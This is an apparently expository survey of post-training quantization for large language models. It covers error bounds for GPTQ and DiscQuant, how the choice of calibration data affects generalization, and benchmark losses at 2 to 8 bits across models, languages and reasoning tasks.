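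Their guarantee for new inputs therefore covers only random combinations of the chosen ones, with no component in any other direction. It is weak even for these combinations. With m chosen inputs and N features, the error bound for Gaussian inputs of length about 1 is of order m^(3/2)·log N/√N. Ignoring the constant and the logarithm, this is below 1 only if N is larger than m³, so with 4,096 features there must be fewer than 16 chosen inputs.

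### Calibration sets with more tokens than features

The four-weight example has fewer chosen inputs than features, but a typical calibration set has far more. X then usually has full rank, meaning that no feature is an exact linear combination of the others. Xd = 0 then holds only if d = 0, so every nonzero weight error d changes the output on at least one calibration input. But the change can be very small. For a direction u of length 1, an error of size c along u alone adds c²‖Xu‖² to the summed squared error, and this amount is tiny if the calibration tokens rarely have a sizeable component along u.

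Zhao and colleagues used a two-feature example to prove that the rounding with the lowest calibration error can be the wrong one, even when the calibration set has full rank. In one version, the weights are (−0.1, 1) and the grid is −1, 0, 1. Suppose the calibration inputs all lie close to (1, 0.1), with just enough scatter to give X full rank. The exact output on (1, 0.1) is 0. Round-to-nearest gives the weights (0, 1) and an output of 0.1. The weights (0, 0) give an output of 0, so their calibration error is lower, even though the second weight was already on the grid and has moved by a full step. On the new input (0, 1), whose norm is no larger than the calibration inputs' norms, round-to-nearest has no error, while the weights (0, 0) have an error of 1.

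More text from the same source would not change this choice. As the sample grows, the rounding with the lowest sample error converges to the one with the lowest average error over the whole source, which here is (0, 0). Zhao and colleagues proved this convergence for any finite grid on which a single rounding has the lowest average error.

The error on a new input z differs from the error on a calibration input x by at most ‖z − x‖·‖d‖, so a dense enough calibration sample would also limit the error on new inputs. Lybrand and Saab considered this kind of argument and found that it needs on the order of (1/ε)^k inputs to have one within ε of every point in a k-dimensional set. For ε = 0.1, the usual 262,144 tokens would be enough for about five dimensions.

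In real models, calibration inputs can be spread very unevenly across directions. *Quantizing Looped Transformers* (Li, 2026) measures this in models that pass their data through the same block several times. Each eigenvalue of XᵀX is the sum of the squared components of all inputs along one direction, and Li counted the eigenvalues larger than a thousandth of the largest. In Huginn-3.5B, on the first pass over 50 mathematics prompts, the matrix at the entrance to the loop had 43 such eigenvalues out of 10,560. One feed-forward matrix had 65 out of 17,920, and the attention matrices had about 1,050 out of 5,280. With 1,000 prompts, the count at the entrance fell to 20, because directions near the threshold became weaker relative to the number of tokens.

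These weak directions matter in Huginn because later passes use different directions from the first. The 32 strongest directions of the model's internal state on the first pass were almost perpendicular to the 32 strongest on the last. Li compared 4-bit versions of nine looped models. GPTQ calibrated only on the first pass did worse than round-to-nearest on the main test for five of them, while GPTQ calibrated on all passes beat both other methods on all nine. The experiment shows that fitting the rounding to the wrong inputs can be worse than round-to-nearest, which ignores the inputs, but these failure rates do not carry over to ordinary transformers because they use each block only once.

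In some models X does not have full rank. A mixture-of-experts model has many feed-forward parts, called experts, in each block and sends each token to only a few of them, so an expert's calibration matrix contains only the tokens that reached it. *Scale-QLoRA* (2026) reports figures for DeepSeek-V4, calibrated with 1.57 million tokens. With text from Banking77, a set of bank customers' questions, 33.7% of the matrices examined received fewer tokens than their 4,096 input features. With Spider, a set of database questions, the share was 54.3%. Forty of the model's 11,008 experts received no tokens.

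For experts with too few tokens, GPTQ can invert its matrix only because of the added λ. The effect on accuracy is less clear. On Spider, merging a fine-tuned adapter into the 4-bit model changed accuracy by +0.6 percentage points with GPTQ, the same as with round-to-nearest. *Scale-QLoRA* therefore treats the missing tokens as a limit on the guarantee, not as a reason to doubt the measured accuracy. *Baichuan-M3* (2026), which describes a medical model, reports that rarely used experts had larger quantization errors, which could make accuracy drop unpredictably. Its developers calibrated on the model's own answers to prompts from many fields so that nearly all experts received tokens.

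### A limit for every input of one layer

The calibration error does imply a limit for new inputs, but this limit depends on the input. Suppose the developer knows a number B with

‖Xd‖² + λ‖d‖² ≤ B².

For GPTQ on an infinite grid, the theorem of Zhang and colleagues gives B² = (δ²/4)·(‖X‖_F² + λN). The developer can also calculate the left-hand side from the quantized weights. This calculation requires no assumption about the grid and often gives a smaller B.

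Write M = XᵀX + λI, so that the left-hand side equals dᵀMd. The limit then follows in three steps:

1. Because λ is positive, M has an invertible symmetric square root M^(1/2). The error on a new input z can therefore be written as z·d = (M^(−1/2)z)·(M^(1/2)d).
2. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the product of two vectors is never larger in size than the product of their lengths.
3. The squared lengths of these two vectors are zᵀM⁻¹z and dᵀMd, and the second is at most B².

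So every input z satisfies

|z·d| ≤ B·√(zᵀ(XᵀX + λI)⁻¹z).

The square root measures how unusual z is compared with the calibration inputs. M is large in directions where those inputs often have large components, so its inverse is small there. An input along such a direction gets a lower value than an equally long input along a direction where the calibration inputs rarely have large components. Doubling z doubles the value. Statisticians call the square of this quantity, without λ, leverage, and use it to find unusual data points in a regression.

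### A common and a rare feature

Suppose a layer has two features and 10,000 calibration tokens. The first feature is +1 or −1 on every token. The second is +1 or −1 on 50 tokens and 0 on the rest, with signs that make the two columns of X perpendicular. Then XᵀX has 10,000 and 50 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. GPTQ's usual λ is about 50 here, so M has about 10,050 and 100 on its diagonal. The formula for GPTQ gives B ≈ 50.4δ.

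| New input z | Square root | Limit on the error |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 0.010 | 0.5δ |
| (0, 1) | 0.100 | 5.0δ |
| (1, 1) | 0.100 | 5.1δ |
| (0, 3) | 0.300 | 15.1δ |

The limit is ten times higher for the rare feature than for the common one. If the rare feature never occurred in the calibration text, the limit for (0, 1) would rise to about 7.1δ. If λ were also removed, there would be no limit, because the second weight could change by any amount without affecting any calibration output.

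In this case, the limit for the rare feature is higher than necessary for GPTQ. The two columns are perpendicular, so GPTQ makes no corrections and neither weight moves by more than δ/2. The error on (0, 1) is therefore at most 0.5δ. The limit is higher because it depends only on the total B², which would also allow d = (0, 5δ), with all of the permitted error on the rare feature. Large errors on rare features arise when GPTQ changes a weakly constrained weight to correct the error from another weight.

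### The size of the limit in a real layer

The same allowance for concentrated error makes the limit high in wide layers. Suppose GPTQ quantizes a layer with 4,096 features, using the usual λ and 262,144 calibration tokens, and every calibration and new input has squared length 4,096. If the calibration inputs use all directions equally, the error limit for any single new input is 2,048δ, while the limit for the root-mean-square error on the calibration inputs is about 32δ. Round-to-nearest guarantees the same 2,048δ limit without any calibration.

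The error limit is lower for familiar inputs if the calibration inputs use only a few directions. Suppose the calibration inputs lie in a 100-dimensional subspace and use its directions equally. The limit is then about 320δ for a new input in that subspace and about 20,600δ for one perpendicular to it, which is ten times the round-to-nearest guarantee. These are calculated limits, not measured errors, but they have the same cause as the fixed sum of squared errors. GPTQ may move the weights further, which can increase the error in directions that the calibration text does not use.

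A larger λ reduces this risk but raises the error limit for familiar inputs. If λ is 100 times its usual value, the limit for the perpendicular input falls to about 2,900δ, while the limit for the familiar one rises to about 450δ. Which setting is better depends on how often prompts produce inputs outside the calibration directions, which the calibration error alone does not measure.

Zhao and colleagues make a different assumption about new inputs in their worst-case analysis. They add a limited total amount of variation to the calibration inputs, but allow more of it in directions where those inputs were small, because a feature close to zero in the sample may become large in other text. In the limit above, a large value in such a feature counts as very unusual. A developer who expects such values needs to allow for a large square root, which makes the guaranteed error large.

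### The input the layer actually receives

The limit covers the error from rounding one neuron's weights in one layer, but not the error from rounding activations. Applying it requires knowing z, the vector that reaches the layer. Because z cannot be read directly from the prompt, one has to run the model up to that layer or prove something about every vector that could reach it.

Quantizing earlier layers changes this vector from z to z̃. The difference between the original and the quantized output is then

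z·w − z̃·q = (z − z̃)·w + z̃·(w − q).

Like GPTQ's bound on the calibration inputs, the limit applies only to the second term, with z̃ in place of z. If the developer calibrated on the partly quantized model, X̃ also replaces X. The first term comes from earlier layers and would remain even if this layer kept its original weights.

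## When the error is small on average over new prompts

Rounded weights can produce a large error on an unusual input and still be accurate for nearly everything people type. In the example layer, which has 4,096 features and inputs that use all directions equally, GPTQ's guaranteed limit on the error for any single new input was 2,048δ. A limit on the average error over new inputs can be much lower, but most such limits require an assumption about where those inputs come from.

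### The average error on new inputs

Let z be a random input from the text the model will process later, and let Σ = E[zzᵀ] be its second-moment matrix, where E denotes the average. The entry of Σ for features j and k is the average of z_j·z_k. For the calibration inputs, the corresponding matrix is XᵀX/m. The difference d = w − q no longer changes after rounding, so the average squared error on new inputs is

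E|z·d|² = E[dᵀzzᵀd] = dᵀΣd.

Adding and subtracting dᵀ(XᵀX/m)d gives a formula from Zhang and colleagues:

E|z·d|² = ‖Xd‖²/m + dᵀ(Σ − XᵀX/m)d.

The first term is the mean squared calibration error. The second depends on how the new inputs differ from the calibration inputs along d.

In the earlier layer with a common and a rare feature, XᵀX/m has 1 and 0.005 on its diagonal, because the rare feature appears on 0.5% of calibration tokens. Suppose a rounding method changes the weights by d = (0.5δ, 2δ), and the rare feature appears on 10% of tokens in later text. The calibration error is 0.25δ² + 0.02δ² = 0.27δ². The second term, which comes from the change in frequency, adds (0.1 − 0.005)·4δ² = 0.38δ², so the average squared error more than doubles, to 0.65δ².

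Zhang and colleagues use the formula to identify three ways to lower the error. The first is to fit the calibration data better, which reduces the first term. The second is to keep q close to w, which limits the second term because that term is at most ‖d‖² times the largest absolute eigenvalue of Σ − XᵀX/m. The third is to use more representative calibration text, which lowers the same limit by bringing XᵀX/m closer to Σ. The first two methods often conflict. At the usual λ, GPTQ may move weights about ten times as far as round-to-nearest does, which would make the limit on the second term about 100 times higher.

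### Sampling error and distribution shift

Let Σ_cal be the second-moment matrix of the whole source from which the calibration text comes. The mismatch then splits into two parts:

Σ − XᵀX/m = (Σ − Σ_cal) + (Σ_cal − XᵀX/m).

The last bracket is sampling error, which arises because the sample is finite. The bracket before it is distribution shift, the difference between the calibration source and later use. More text from the same source reduces only the sampling error. For independent samples with finite variances, the error in the estimated matrix shrinks in proportion to 1/√m, as *CoreQ* (2026) notes in its analysis of calibration size.

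In the two-feature example, the rare feature's frequency in a sample of 10,000 independent tokens typically differs from its true value of 0.5% by about 0.07 percentage points. This difference changes the second term by about 0.003δ². With a million tokens, the change falls to 0.0003δ². The shift in frequency from 0.5% to 10% adds 0.38δ² at either sample size.

Estimating a feature's mean square takes more tokens when a few tokens contribute much more than the rest. *Activation Sensitivity as a Unifying Principle for Post-Training Quantization* (2026) bounds the relative error of this estimate for each feature, with each token weighted by a squared gradient length. The bound depends on the ratio between the largest contribution one token can make and the average contribution. With 4,096 features and 262,144 independent tokens, there is a 97% probability that the error is at most 1% when this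 ratio is 1, or at most 34% when it is 1,000. If all tokens have equal weight, a feature that is ±1 on one token in a thousand and otherwise 0 has a ratio of 1,000.

For common text, sampling error seems to have little effect on perplexity at the usual sample sizes. *SpectrumQuant* (2026) reports no statistically significant difference for Llama-2 7B between 64 and 256 calibration samples from WikiText-2. Its results were also broadly consistent when the calibration text came from C4 or PTB, a collection based largely on newspaper articles. That comparison covers only three text collections, which may differ from one another much less than web text differs from, say, program code.

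### A rounding chosen from the sample itself

Even without distribution shift, the usual law of large numbers is not enough to bound the error on new inputs, because it applies to a d chosen before seeing the sample, and GPTQ chooses d afterwards. Features that are unrelated in general can look correlated in a small sample, and GPTQ uses these accidental correlations to cancel errors, so the calibration error understates the error on new inputs. A useful bound must therefore hold for every possible d at once.

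George and Saab (2026), in *Generalization behavior of OPTQ and the role of regularization*, proved such a bound. They assume that the calibration inputs are independent draws from the same distribution as the new ones, and that no input has a squared length above R². If λ is larger than 2R²·ln(N/ε), then with probability at least 1 − ε every d satisfies

E|z·d|² ≤ (‖Xd‖² + λ‖d‖²) / (m·(1 − √(2R²·ln(N/ε)/λ))).

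The proof rescales the space so that Σ + (λ/m)I becomes the identity matrix. After rescaling, no calibration input contributes more than R²/λ in any direction. By the matrix Chernoff inequality, a sum of many small independent contributions is unlikely to fall far below its average in any direction, so with high probability the sample does not greatly understate the error for any d. Without λ, the sample could miss a direction completely.

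The GPTQ theorem limits the quantity ‖Xd‖² + λ‖d‖², so the two results can be combined. The example layer has 4,096 features, 262,144 calibration tokens and inputs of squared length 4,096. For the combined result to hold with 97% probability, λ must exceed about 97,000, or 37 times the usual value. If λ is about 390,000, the root-mean-square error on new inputs is at most about 71δ. That is far below the 2,048δ limit for a single input, but above the 18δ or so that round-to-nearest would typically produce if its errors were independent. Keeping the usual λ would require about 9.7 million independent tokens. These figures are calculated from the formulas.

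George and Saab also recommend a new λ, equal to ‖X‖_F²/(m^(1/3)·min(m, N)^(2/3)) times a constant they set by experiment. With the constant at 1, the example layer's λ is 65,536, which is 25 times the usual value but still below the theorem's threshold. In their tests on artificial data with 64 features, the older recommendations worked well with many samples but could produce large errors with few. The new λ greatly reduced those errors and was similarly accurate with many samples.

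*Saliency-Aware Regularized Quantization Calibration for Large Language Models* (Zhao, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) gives another bound, based on the number K of possible roundings, which are the grid vectors within a distance D of the original weights. If the inputs are independent and have length at most R, then with probability at least 1 − ε the average squared error on new inputs differs from the calibration error by at most D²R²·√(ln(2K/ε)/(2m)). If every weight in the example layer lies halfway between two grid values, there are 2^4096 nearest roundings. The permitted difference alone then corresponds to a root-mean-square error of about 556δ, so this bound is much looser. It is tighter when ‖d‖ is limited to a smaller D, which is why the paper adds a penalty on weight changes to existing methods.

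### An average limit that allows distribution shift

A second theorem from George and Saab makes no assumption about how later text resembles the calibration text. It applies to GPTQ with random rounding. If A is the largest squared column norm of X, their result implies that, averaged over the random roundings,

E|z·d|² ≤ (δ²/4)·(A/λ + 1)·E‖z‖².

The error limit depends on the new inputs only through their average squared length. For the example layer, the root-mean-square error is at most about 322δ with the usual λ. Raising λ to A lowers this limit to about 45δ, and a single random rounding then stays within 262δ with at least 97% probability.

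The larger λ again restricts the corrections that help on familiar text. George and Saab compare the result with round-to-nearest, whose average squared error is generally also proportional to δ²·E‖z‖². With a large enough λ, GPTQ with random rounding is at most a constant factor worse than round-to-nearest even if the calibration text is a poor match for the new prompts, though the theorem does not show that it is better.

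### DiscQuant's treatment of the whole network

The bounds above concern the output of one layer. In *DiscQuant*, Chee, Backurs and colleagues (2025) instead consider the loss f(w; s), which measures how badly a network with weights w predicts a text s. Here w lists all n weights of the model. For small weight changes, a first-order expansion gives

f(q; s) − f(w; s) ≈ g_s·(q − w),

where the gradient g_s contains the rate at which the loss changes with each weight. The gradient accounts for all later layers, so the formula needs no separate bound for each layer.

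Earlier work often ignored this first-order term because training brings the average gradient close to zero. The gradients for individual texts are much larger. Using 8,192 text samples, Chee and colleagues found that the average gradient of Llama-3.1-8B had a squared length of 1.6, while the individual gradients had an average squared length of 107. A rounding should therefore make g_s·(q − w) small for each text.

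Suppose each weight may move only to the grid value just below or just above it. Let x_j be 0 for the lower value and 1 for the upper one, and let y_j be the original weight's position between them. The possible x form an n-dimensional cube. Requiring no first-order change in the loss on m sample texts adds m linear equations, g_i·(x − y) = 0. The part of the cube that satisfies them is a polytope, a shape with flat sides, and it contains y.

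At a corner of this polytope, at least n constraints hold exactly. At most m of these come from the sample texts, so at least n − m come from the sides of the cube, where a coordinate equals 0 or 1. At most m weights therefore remain unrounded. For 8 billion weights and 8,192 texts, that is about one weight in a million. Sao and colleagues used the same idea for a single layer, with its inputs in place of the gradients.

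### Why the choice of corner matters

Suppose three weights each lie halfway between two grid values, and the one sample text has gradient (1, 1, 1). Each weight's position xᵢ runs from 0 at the lower grid value to 1 at the upper one. The loss on the sample text does not change to first order as long as x₁ + x₂ + x₃ = 1.5. This plane cuts the cube of possible positions in a hexagon whose corners are the six orderings of 0, ½ and 1, so two weights are fully rounded at every corner.

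For a new text with gradient (1, −1, 0), the change is δ(x₁ − x₂). This is ±δ/2 at four of the corners and ±δ at the other two. A rule that always chooses (0, 1, ½) has a squared error of δ² on this text, while choosing a corner at random gives an average squared error of 0.5δ².

With billions of weights, the difference can be far greater. The squared length of x − y can be close to n/4, and a fixed rule could put most of that length in a direction that matters for new texts but is missing from the sample. Chee and colleagues expect that any deterministic choice of corner will most likely fail to generalize. Their proof uses a random walk that Lovett and Meka published in 2012:

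1. Start at y, the original weights.
2. Take a very small random step in a direction that keeps all m equations satisfied.
3. When a coordinate reaches 0 or 1, fix it there.
4. Continue until at most 16m coordinates remain unfixed.

Each run of the walk fixes at least half of the remaining coordinates with probability at least 1/10, and the algorithm repeats runs that fail. Reducing the number of unfixed weights from 8 billion to 16 × 8,192 takes 16 successful runs.

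The walk has no preferred direction apart from its constraints. During one run, the average squared movement along any fixed direction of length 1 stays below a constant, regardless of n. To see why this helps, let Σ_g be the second-moment matrix of the gradients, and let G be the matrix whose rows are the m sample gradients. Because x − y is perpendicular to every sample gradient, the first term in the earlier decomposition is zero. The average squared error on new texts, in units of δ², is therefore

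(x − y)ᵀ(Σ_g − GᵀG/m)(x − y).

Averaged over one run of the walk, this is at most a constant times the sum of the absolute eigenvalues of the matrix in brackets. The problem is then to estimate Σ_g from m samples. A small number of texts can be enough only if a few directions account for most of the variation in the gradients.

### DiscQuant's theorem and its rate

The theorem has three main assumptions:

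- The sample gradients and new gradients are independent draws from the same distribution, with m at most n/16.
- The eigenvalues μ₁ ≥ μ₂ ≥ … of Σ_g decay at least as fast as a power: μ_k ≤ μ₁/k^α for some α above 1.
- Fourth moments are bounded. For some constant β and every direction θ, E(g·θ)⁴ ≤ β·(E(g·θ)²)².

Chee and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the walk then rounds all but a constant times m of the weights and achieves

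E(g·(x − y))² ≤ C·μ₁·m^(−min(1/2, α−1))·(ln n)².

The constant C depends on α and β. Multiplying the result by δ² gives the average squared change in loss, to first order.

They checked the decay by computing about 8,000 gradients for real models and projecting them at random onto 2,048 dimensions. The eigenvalues fell quickly, but they give no fitted value for α, and the projected matrix has only 2,048 eigenvalues, while the assumption covers billions. They also argue that α must be at least 1 because the gradients have limited length. But if α is only slightly above 1, the exponent α − 1 is close to 0, and adding texts barely improves the bound.

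For n = 8 billion, (ln n)² is about 520. If C = 1 and α = 1.5, the bound falls below μ₁ only when √m exceeds 520, which requires about 270,000 texts, or about 550 million tokens at 2,048 tokens per text. The practical runs of DiscQuant used at most 8,192 texts. The appendix proves a sharper version of the bound, in which ln(n/m) replaces one factor of ln n and the other factor of ln n appears only at α = 1.5. The table shows the number of texts at which each version falls below μ₁, with all constants set to 1.

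| α | Main theorem | Sharper version |
|---|---|---|
| 1.25 | 73 billion | 26,000 |
| 1.5 | 270,000 | 70,000 |
| 2 | 270,000 | 300 |

The first entry exceeds the 500 million texts the theorem allows for this model. The real constants also depend on α, so these figures indicate only how sensitive the result is to a quantity nobody has measured accurately.

Besides, μ₁ is an easy target to meet. Independent random rounding produces uncorrelated errors, so the average of (g·(x − y))² is at most a quarter of the sum of the eigenvalues. At α = 1.5, the decay assumption limits this to 0.65μ₁. Independent rounding needs no sample texts and rounds every weight. With C = 1, the main theorem improves on it only above about 630,000 texts. For Llama-3.1-8B, whose eigenvalues sum to about 107, the root-mean-square change in loss from independent random rounding would be at most 5.2δ, again to first order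 and assuming the same step δ for every weight.

### How well the assumptions hold

The usual calibration tokens come from only 128 passages, which weakens the bounds that assume tokens are independent. The proof by George and Saab still works if each passage counts as one sample, but the required λ becomes 2,048 times larger, because the vectors for all the tokens in a passage might point in the same direction. For the example layer, the limit on the root-mean-square error rises from 71δ to about 2,290δ, which is higher than the worst case for round-to-nearest. Tokens within real passages vary more than this calculation assumes, so 71δ and 2,290δ are the extremes. DiscQuant's theorem also holds when each sample is a whole text, however dependent its tokens are, but m is then the number of texts instead of tokens.

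The assumption about fourth moments largely excludes rare features. If the gradients have a component along some direction on only 0.5% of texts, with the same size each time, β must be at least 200, compared with 3 for Gaussian gradients. The error bound in the proof grows roughly with √β, so for α of 1.5 or more, raising β from 3 to 200 requires about 50 times as many texts for the same guarantee.

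The first-order expansion is accurate only when the weight changes are small, because doubling δ doubles the first-order term but quadruples the second-order term. Chee and colleagues found that the predicted change in loss correlated well with the actual change on WikiText-2 at 4.25 bits per weight. At 3 bits, round-to-nearest raised the perplexity of Llama-3.1-8B from 8.7 to about 4,400, which is far too large a change for a first-order expansion. The random walk removes the first-order term on the sample texts, so any remaining change in loss there comes from higher-order terms, which the theorem does not bound.

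The algorithm in the proof would need about 131 terabytes to store 8,192 gradients for 8 billion weights at 16 bits, so the practical version of DiscQuant works differently. It uses gradient descent to make the quantized model's next-token probabilities match the original model's, and it measures the mismatch by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. This divergence has no first-order term, and its second-order term is an average of squared first-order changes in the log-probabilities of tokens, so the argument about corners still applies. But the method steers towards the corner closest to the original weights instead of taking a random walk, and it uses round-to-nearest for any weights left over. The theorem does not cover this procedure, although the procedure beat GPTQ on many of the benchmarks in the paper.

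Finally, the average error can be small even if a few errors are large. If the root-mean-square error is 1, up to 1% of inputs can have an error of 10. In a text of 2,048 tokens, that is about 20 tokens. A fourth-moment bound with β = 3 lowers this limit to 0.03%, but one with β = 200 gives no improvement. In the two-feature example, the root-mean-square calibration error is 0.52δ, but a token on which both features equal 1 has an error of 2.5δ. If one prompt in a thousand contained the rare feature on every token, those prompts would add only about 0.004δ² to the average squared error, but the root-mean-square error on them would be about 2.1δ.

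## What tests on unseen prompts show

Benchmark scores, like the averages in the theorems, are averages over new inputs, but they cover the whole model. Chee and colleagues tested Phi-3-mini, a Microsoft model with 3.8 billion weights, after calibrating on RedPajama, an open collection of mostly web text. At 3.25 bits per weight, each weight has a 3-bit code and each group of 64 weights shares a 16-bit step.

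| Rounding | Bits | WikiText perplexity | PIQA | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 16 | 9.5 | 80.8% | 70.4% | 84.4% |
| Round-to-nearest | 3.25 | 22.5 | 72.5% | 53.2% | 31.0% |
| GPTQ | 3.25 | 13.8 | 77.3% | 59.0% | 54.3% |
| DiscQuant | 3.25 | 12.6 | 78.7% | 60.7% | 64.2% |
| Round-to-nearest | 4.25 | 11.2 | 79.3% | 67.5% | 64.4% |
| GPTQ | 4.25 | 10.3 | 79.7% | 68.5% | 81.0% |
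| DiscQuant | 4.25 | 10.2 | 80.7% | 68.4% | 80.7% |

In PIQA, the model chooses which of two ways of doing an everyday task makes sense. MMLU consists of exam questions with four options. GSM8K contains school mathematics problems, and the model has to write out a solution.

Calibrating on web text helps with mathematics. At 3.25 bits, Phi-3-mini solves 54.3% of GSM8K problems with GPTQ and 31.0% with round-to-nearest. Llama-3.1-8B solves 77.0% before quantization, but at the same bit width it solves 56.3% with GPTQ and 10.8% with round-to-nearest. The worst-case limits for new inputs are too high to predict such an advantage.

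A small loss on one benchmark does not imply a small loss on another. With GPTQ at 3.25 bits, Phi-3-mini loses 3.5 points on PIQA and 30.1 on GSM8K. Guessing explains part of the gap, because a model that guesses gets 50% on PIQA and almost nothing on GSM8K. As a share of the original score above the guessing level, the loss is 11% on PIQA, 25% on MMLU and 36% on GSM8K. The tasks also differ in that PIQA scoring only compares the probabilities the model gives to two fixed answers, while a GSM8K solution requires a long run of suitable tokens.

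One more bit per weight removes most of the loss. At 4.25 bits, the model quantized with GPTQ scores 1.1 points below the original on PIQA and 3.4 points below on GSM8K.

### Changing the calibration text

Chee and colleagues also replaced part of the web text used for calibration with mathematics problems from GSM8K and MetaMathQA, keeping the total at 8,192 samples and the model at 3.25 bits. The larger the share of mathematics, the better both GPTQ and DiscQuant did on GSM8K. Both did worse on PIQA. On HellaSwag, where the model picks the most plausible continuation of a short text, DiscQuant improved and GPTQ declined. Some of the calibration text came from GSM8K itself, so the gain on GSM8K shows the effect of a very close match between calibration and test data.

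Williams and Aletras (2024) made an early comparison of calibration texts for language models, and later papers disagree about what they found. Sukthanker, Grazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond 4 bits*, credit them with showing that task performance depends on the calibration text, though only at 4 bits and mainly for web data. Liu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Quantization Hurts Reasoning?*, cite the same work as evidence that the choice of text has little effect on overall performance.

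Liu and colleagues found that this robustness does not extend to reasoning models, which write out many intermediate steps before they answer. They quantized a small reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, using either WikiText-2 or the model's own solutions to mathematics problems as calibration text. Before quantization, the model averaged 48.7% on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and programming. With GPTQ at 3 bits, it averaged 28.3% when calibrated on WikiText-2 and 38.1% when calibrated on the mathematics solutions. On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition-style problems, switching from WikiText-2 to the mathematics solutions raised the score from 49.4% to 71.6%.

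AWQ rescales the weights before rounding so that those multiplying large features keep more precision. In the same comparison, its average rose only from 32.8% to 34.6% when the calibration text changed from WikiText-2 to mathematics. AWQ therefore scored higher than GPTQ with WikiText-2 but lower with mathematics. For three methods that quantize activations or other intermediate results, the average changed by less than one point.

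The difference between GPTQ and AWQ is consistent with how each uses the calibration text. AWQ uses the average size of each feature, while GPTQ also relies on the correlations between features. Liu and colleagues found that mathematics and Wikipedia text produce large values in the same features, but that their full activation vectors form separate clusters. This evidence is suggestive but weak, because the clusters appear in a two-dimensional map of 128 tokens from each source. The experiment also covers only one small model, at a bit width where every method seriously damages it.

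At 2 bits, the calibration text has large effects on bigger models too. Sukthanker and colleagues used YAQA, a method that encodes several weights together instead of placing each on a uniform grid. The table shows average scores on seven question-answering tests and on two generation tests, GSM8K and the programming benchmark HumanEval.

| Model | Test type | Original | 2 bits, web text | 2 bits, reasoning text |
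|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-mini | Question answering | 71.0 | 63.3 | 58.5 |
| | Generation | 73.2 | 12.2 | 37.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Question answering | 73.1 | 65.1 | 62.1 |
| | Generation | 42.9 | 9.6 | 26.6 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | Question answering | 72.6 | 66.0 | 64.5 |
| | Generation | 61.8 | 54.0 | 61.8 |

Calibrating on reasoning text improved generation for all three models and made question answering slightly worse. Sukthanker and colleagues also tried mixtures of sources, which take little compute to test because a mixture's input statistics are the weighted average of those from each source. Across all calibration sets, average question-answering scores varied by 4 to 7 points and average generation scores by 14 to 27.

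### Where the choice matters little

The number of calibration samples usually has little effect on perplexity. *LoopQuant* (2026), which quantizes models that reuse the same blocks, reports that WikiText-2 perplexity changed by less than 0.05 between 32 and 512 samples. *All for 1-Bit* (2026) found that perplexity varied little over the same range of sample counts, even though its method stores one bit per weight. In *Enhancing Post-Training Quantization via Future Activation Awareness* (2026), AWQ gave Qwen2.5-7B a WikiText-2 perplexity between 8.01 and 8.21 with 16 to 128 samples, and more samples did not consistently lower it.

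These results agree with *SpectrumQuant*'s comparison of sample sizes, but they do not test distribution shift, because all the samples in each comparison came from one source.

Some studies also found that changing the source of the calibration text had little effect. *Fractional Power-of-Two Quantization for Efficient and Effective Multiplier-Free LLM Inference* (2026) reports only a modest loss for a 4-bit Llama-3-8B when C4 replaced WikiText-2. *TWLA* (2026), whose method allows three values per weight, found similar accuracy with C4 and WikiText-2 but clearly lower accuracy with PTB. Each paper tested its own method, and C4 and WikiText-2 are both general English prose.

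The choice of calibration data can affect perplexity more than multiple-choice accuracy. In *LoopQuant*, calibrating Ouro-1.4B on C4 instead of WikiText-2 lowered its perplexity on C4 from 14.00 to 11.86, while its accuracy on downstream tasks changed only moderately.

In *CafeQ*, Singh, Diggavi and Suresh (2025) chose transformations and roundings without calibration text, by minimizing a substitute for the quantization loss that requires no data. For Gemma 2 9B at 3 bits, this raised the average benchmark score from a baseline of 52.0 to 60.6, and they describe the method's performance as comparable to GPTQ's. Some of the benefit of careful rounding is therefore available without information about the prompts.

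Sukthanker and colleagues say that the choice of calibration data hardly matters at 4 bits. In their own 4-bit tests, which all used web text for calibration, question answering scores fell by a small amount, between 1.3 and 2.3 points. But in generation, Phi-4-mini lost 7.4 points and Llama-3.1-8B lost 4.9, while Qwen3-30B-A3B gained 4.4. They do not take that gain as evidence that quantization improves a model. Better calibration text could still reduce the losses at 4 bits.

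### Long inputs and other languages

A typical calibration segment has 2,048 tokens, but current models accept inputs many times longer. Mekala, Atmakuru and colleagues (2025), in *Does quantization affect models' performance on long-context tasks?*, tested five Llama-3.1 and Qwen-2.5 models with 7 to 72 billion weights. In most of the tests, the model had to find facts hidden in texts of about 64,000 or 128,000 tokens. In others, it answered questions about whole novels or wrote biographies and stories.

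Averaged over models and tasks, the two 8-bit formats lost less than one percentage point. At 4 bits, the average loss was 1.8 points with AWQ, 2.7 with GPTQ and 6.9 with NF4, a format with 16 unevenly spaced values. Losses in finding facts grew as inputs got longer.

Individual results varied much more than these averages. On a multilingual version of the search task, Llama-3.1 70B lost 59 points with NF4, while Qwen-2.5 72B gained 0.6. Even with 8-bit GPTQ, whose average loss over all models and tasks was below one point, Llama-3.1 70B lost 11.1 points on the questions about novels.

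On the multilingual test, which covered 26 languages, 4-bit quantization lowered scores more in other languages than in English. The loss in English ranged from 2.1 to 4.6 points across the 4-bit methods. In other languages with plenty of text online, GPTQ lost 3.8 points and NF4 lost 14. In four languages with little text online, AWQ lost 4.7 points and NF4 lost 8.4. At 8 bits, scores in every language group stayed within two points of the original model's.

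Unfamiliar calibration text cannot be the whole explanation, because NF4 had the largest losses and it uses round-to-nearest, which needs no calibration text. Models may have less room for error on these tasks, whether or not the quantization method uses calibration. Mekala and colleagues varied the test language but not the calibration language, so their results do not show whether calibrating in Hindi or Swahili would reduce the loss in those languages.

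### Long chains of reasoning

Reasoning models generate long outputs. Liu and colleagues tested models with 1.5 to 70 billion weights and allowed up to 32,768 tokens per answer. They also quantized the key-value cache, where the model stores the keys and values of earlier tokens to avoid recomputing them. With 8 bits for weights, activations and cache, the best method for each model lost less than one point on average.

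When only the weights were quantized, to 4 bits, the drop in average score depended on the model. QwQ-32B fell from 78.0% to 77.9% with GPTQ and to 76.5% with AWQ. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-LLaMA-8B lost 1.6 points with GPTQ and 3.4 with AWQ, and the 70B version lost 3.3 and 2.6 respectively. Liu and colleagues describe 4-bit weights as lossless in their abstract, but these figures support that for only some models. At 3 bits, GPTQ lowered QwQ-32B's average by 2.2 points but cut the 8B model's from 59.7% to 32.7%.

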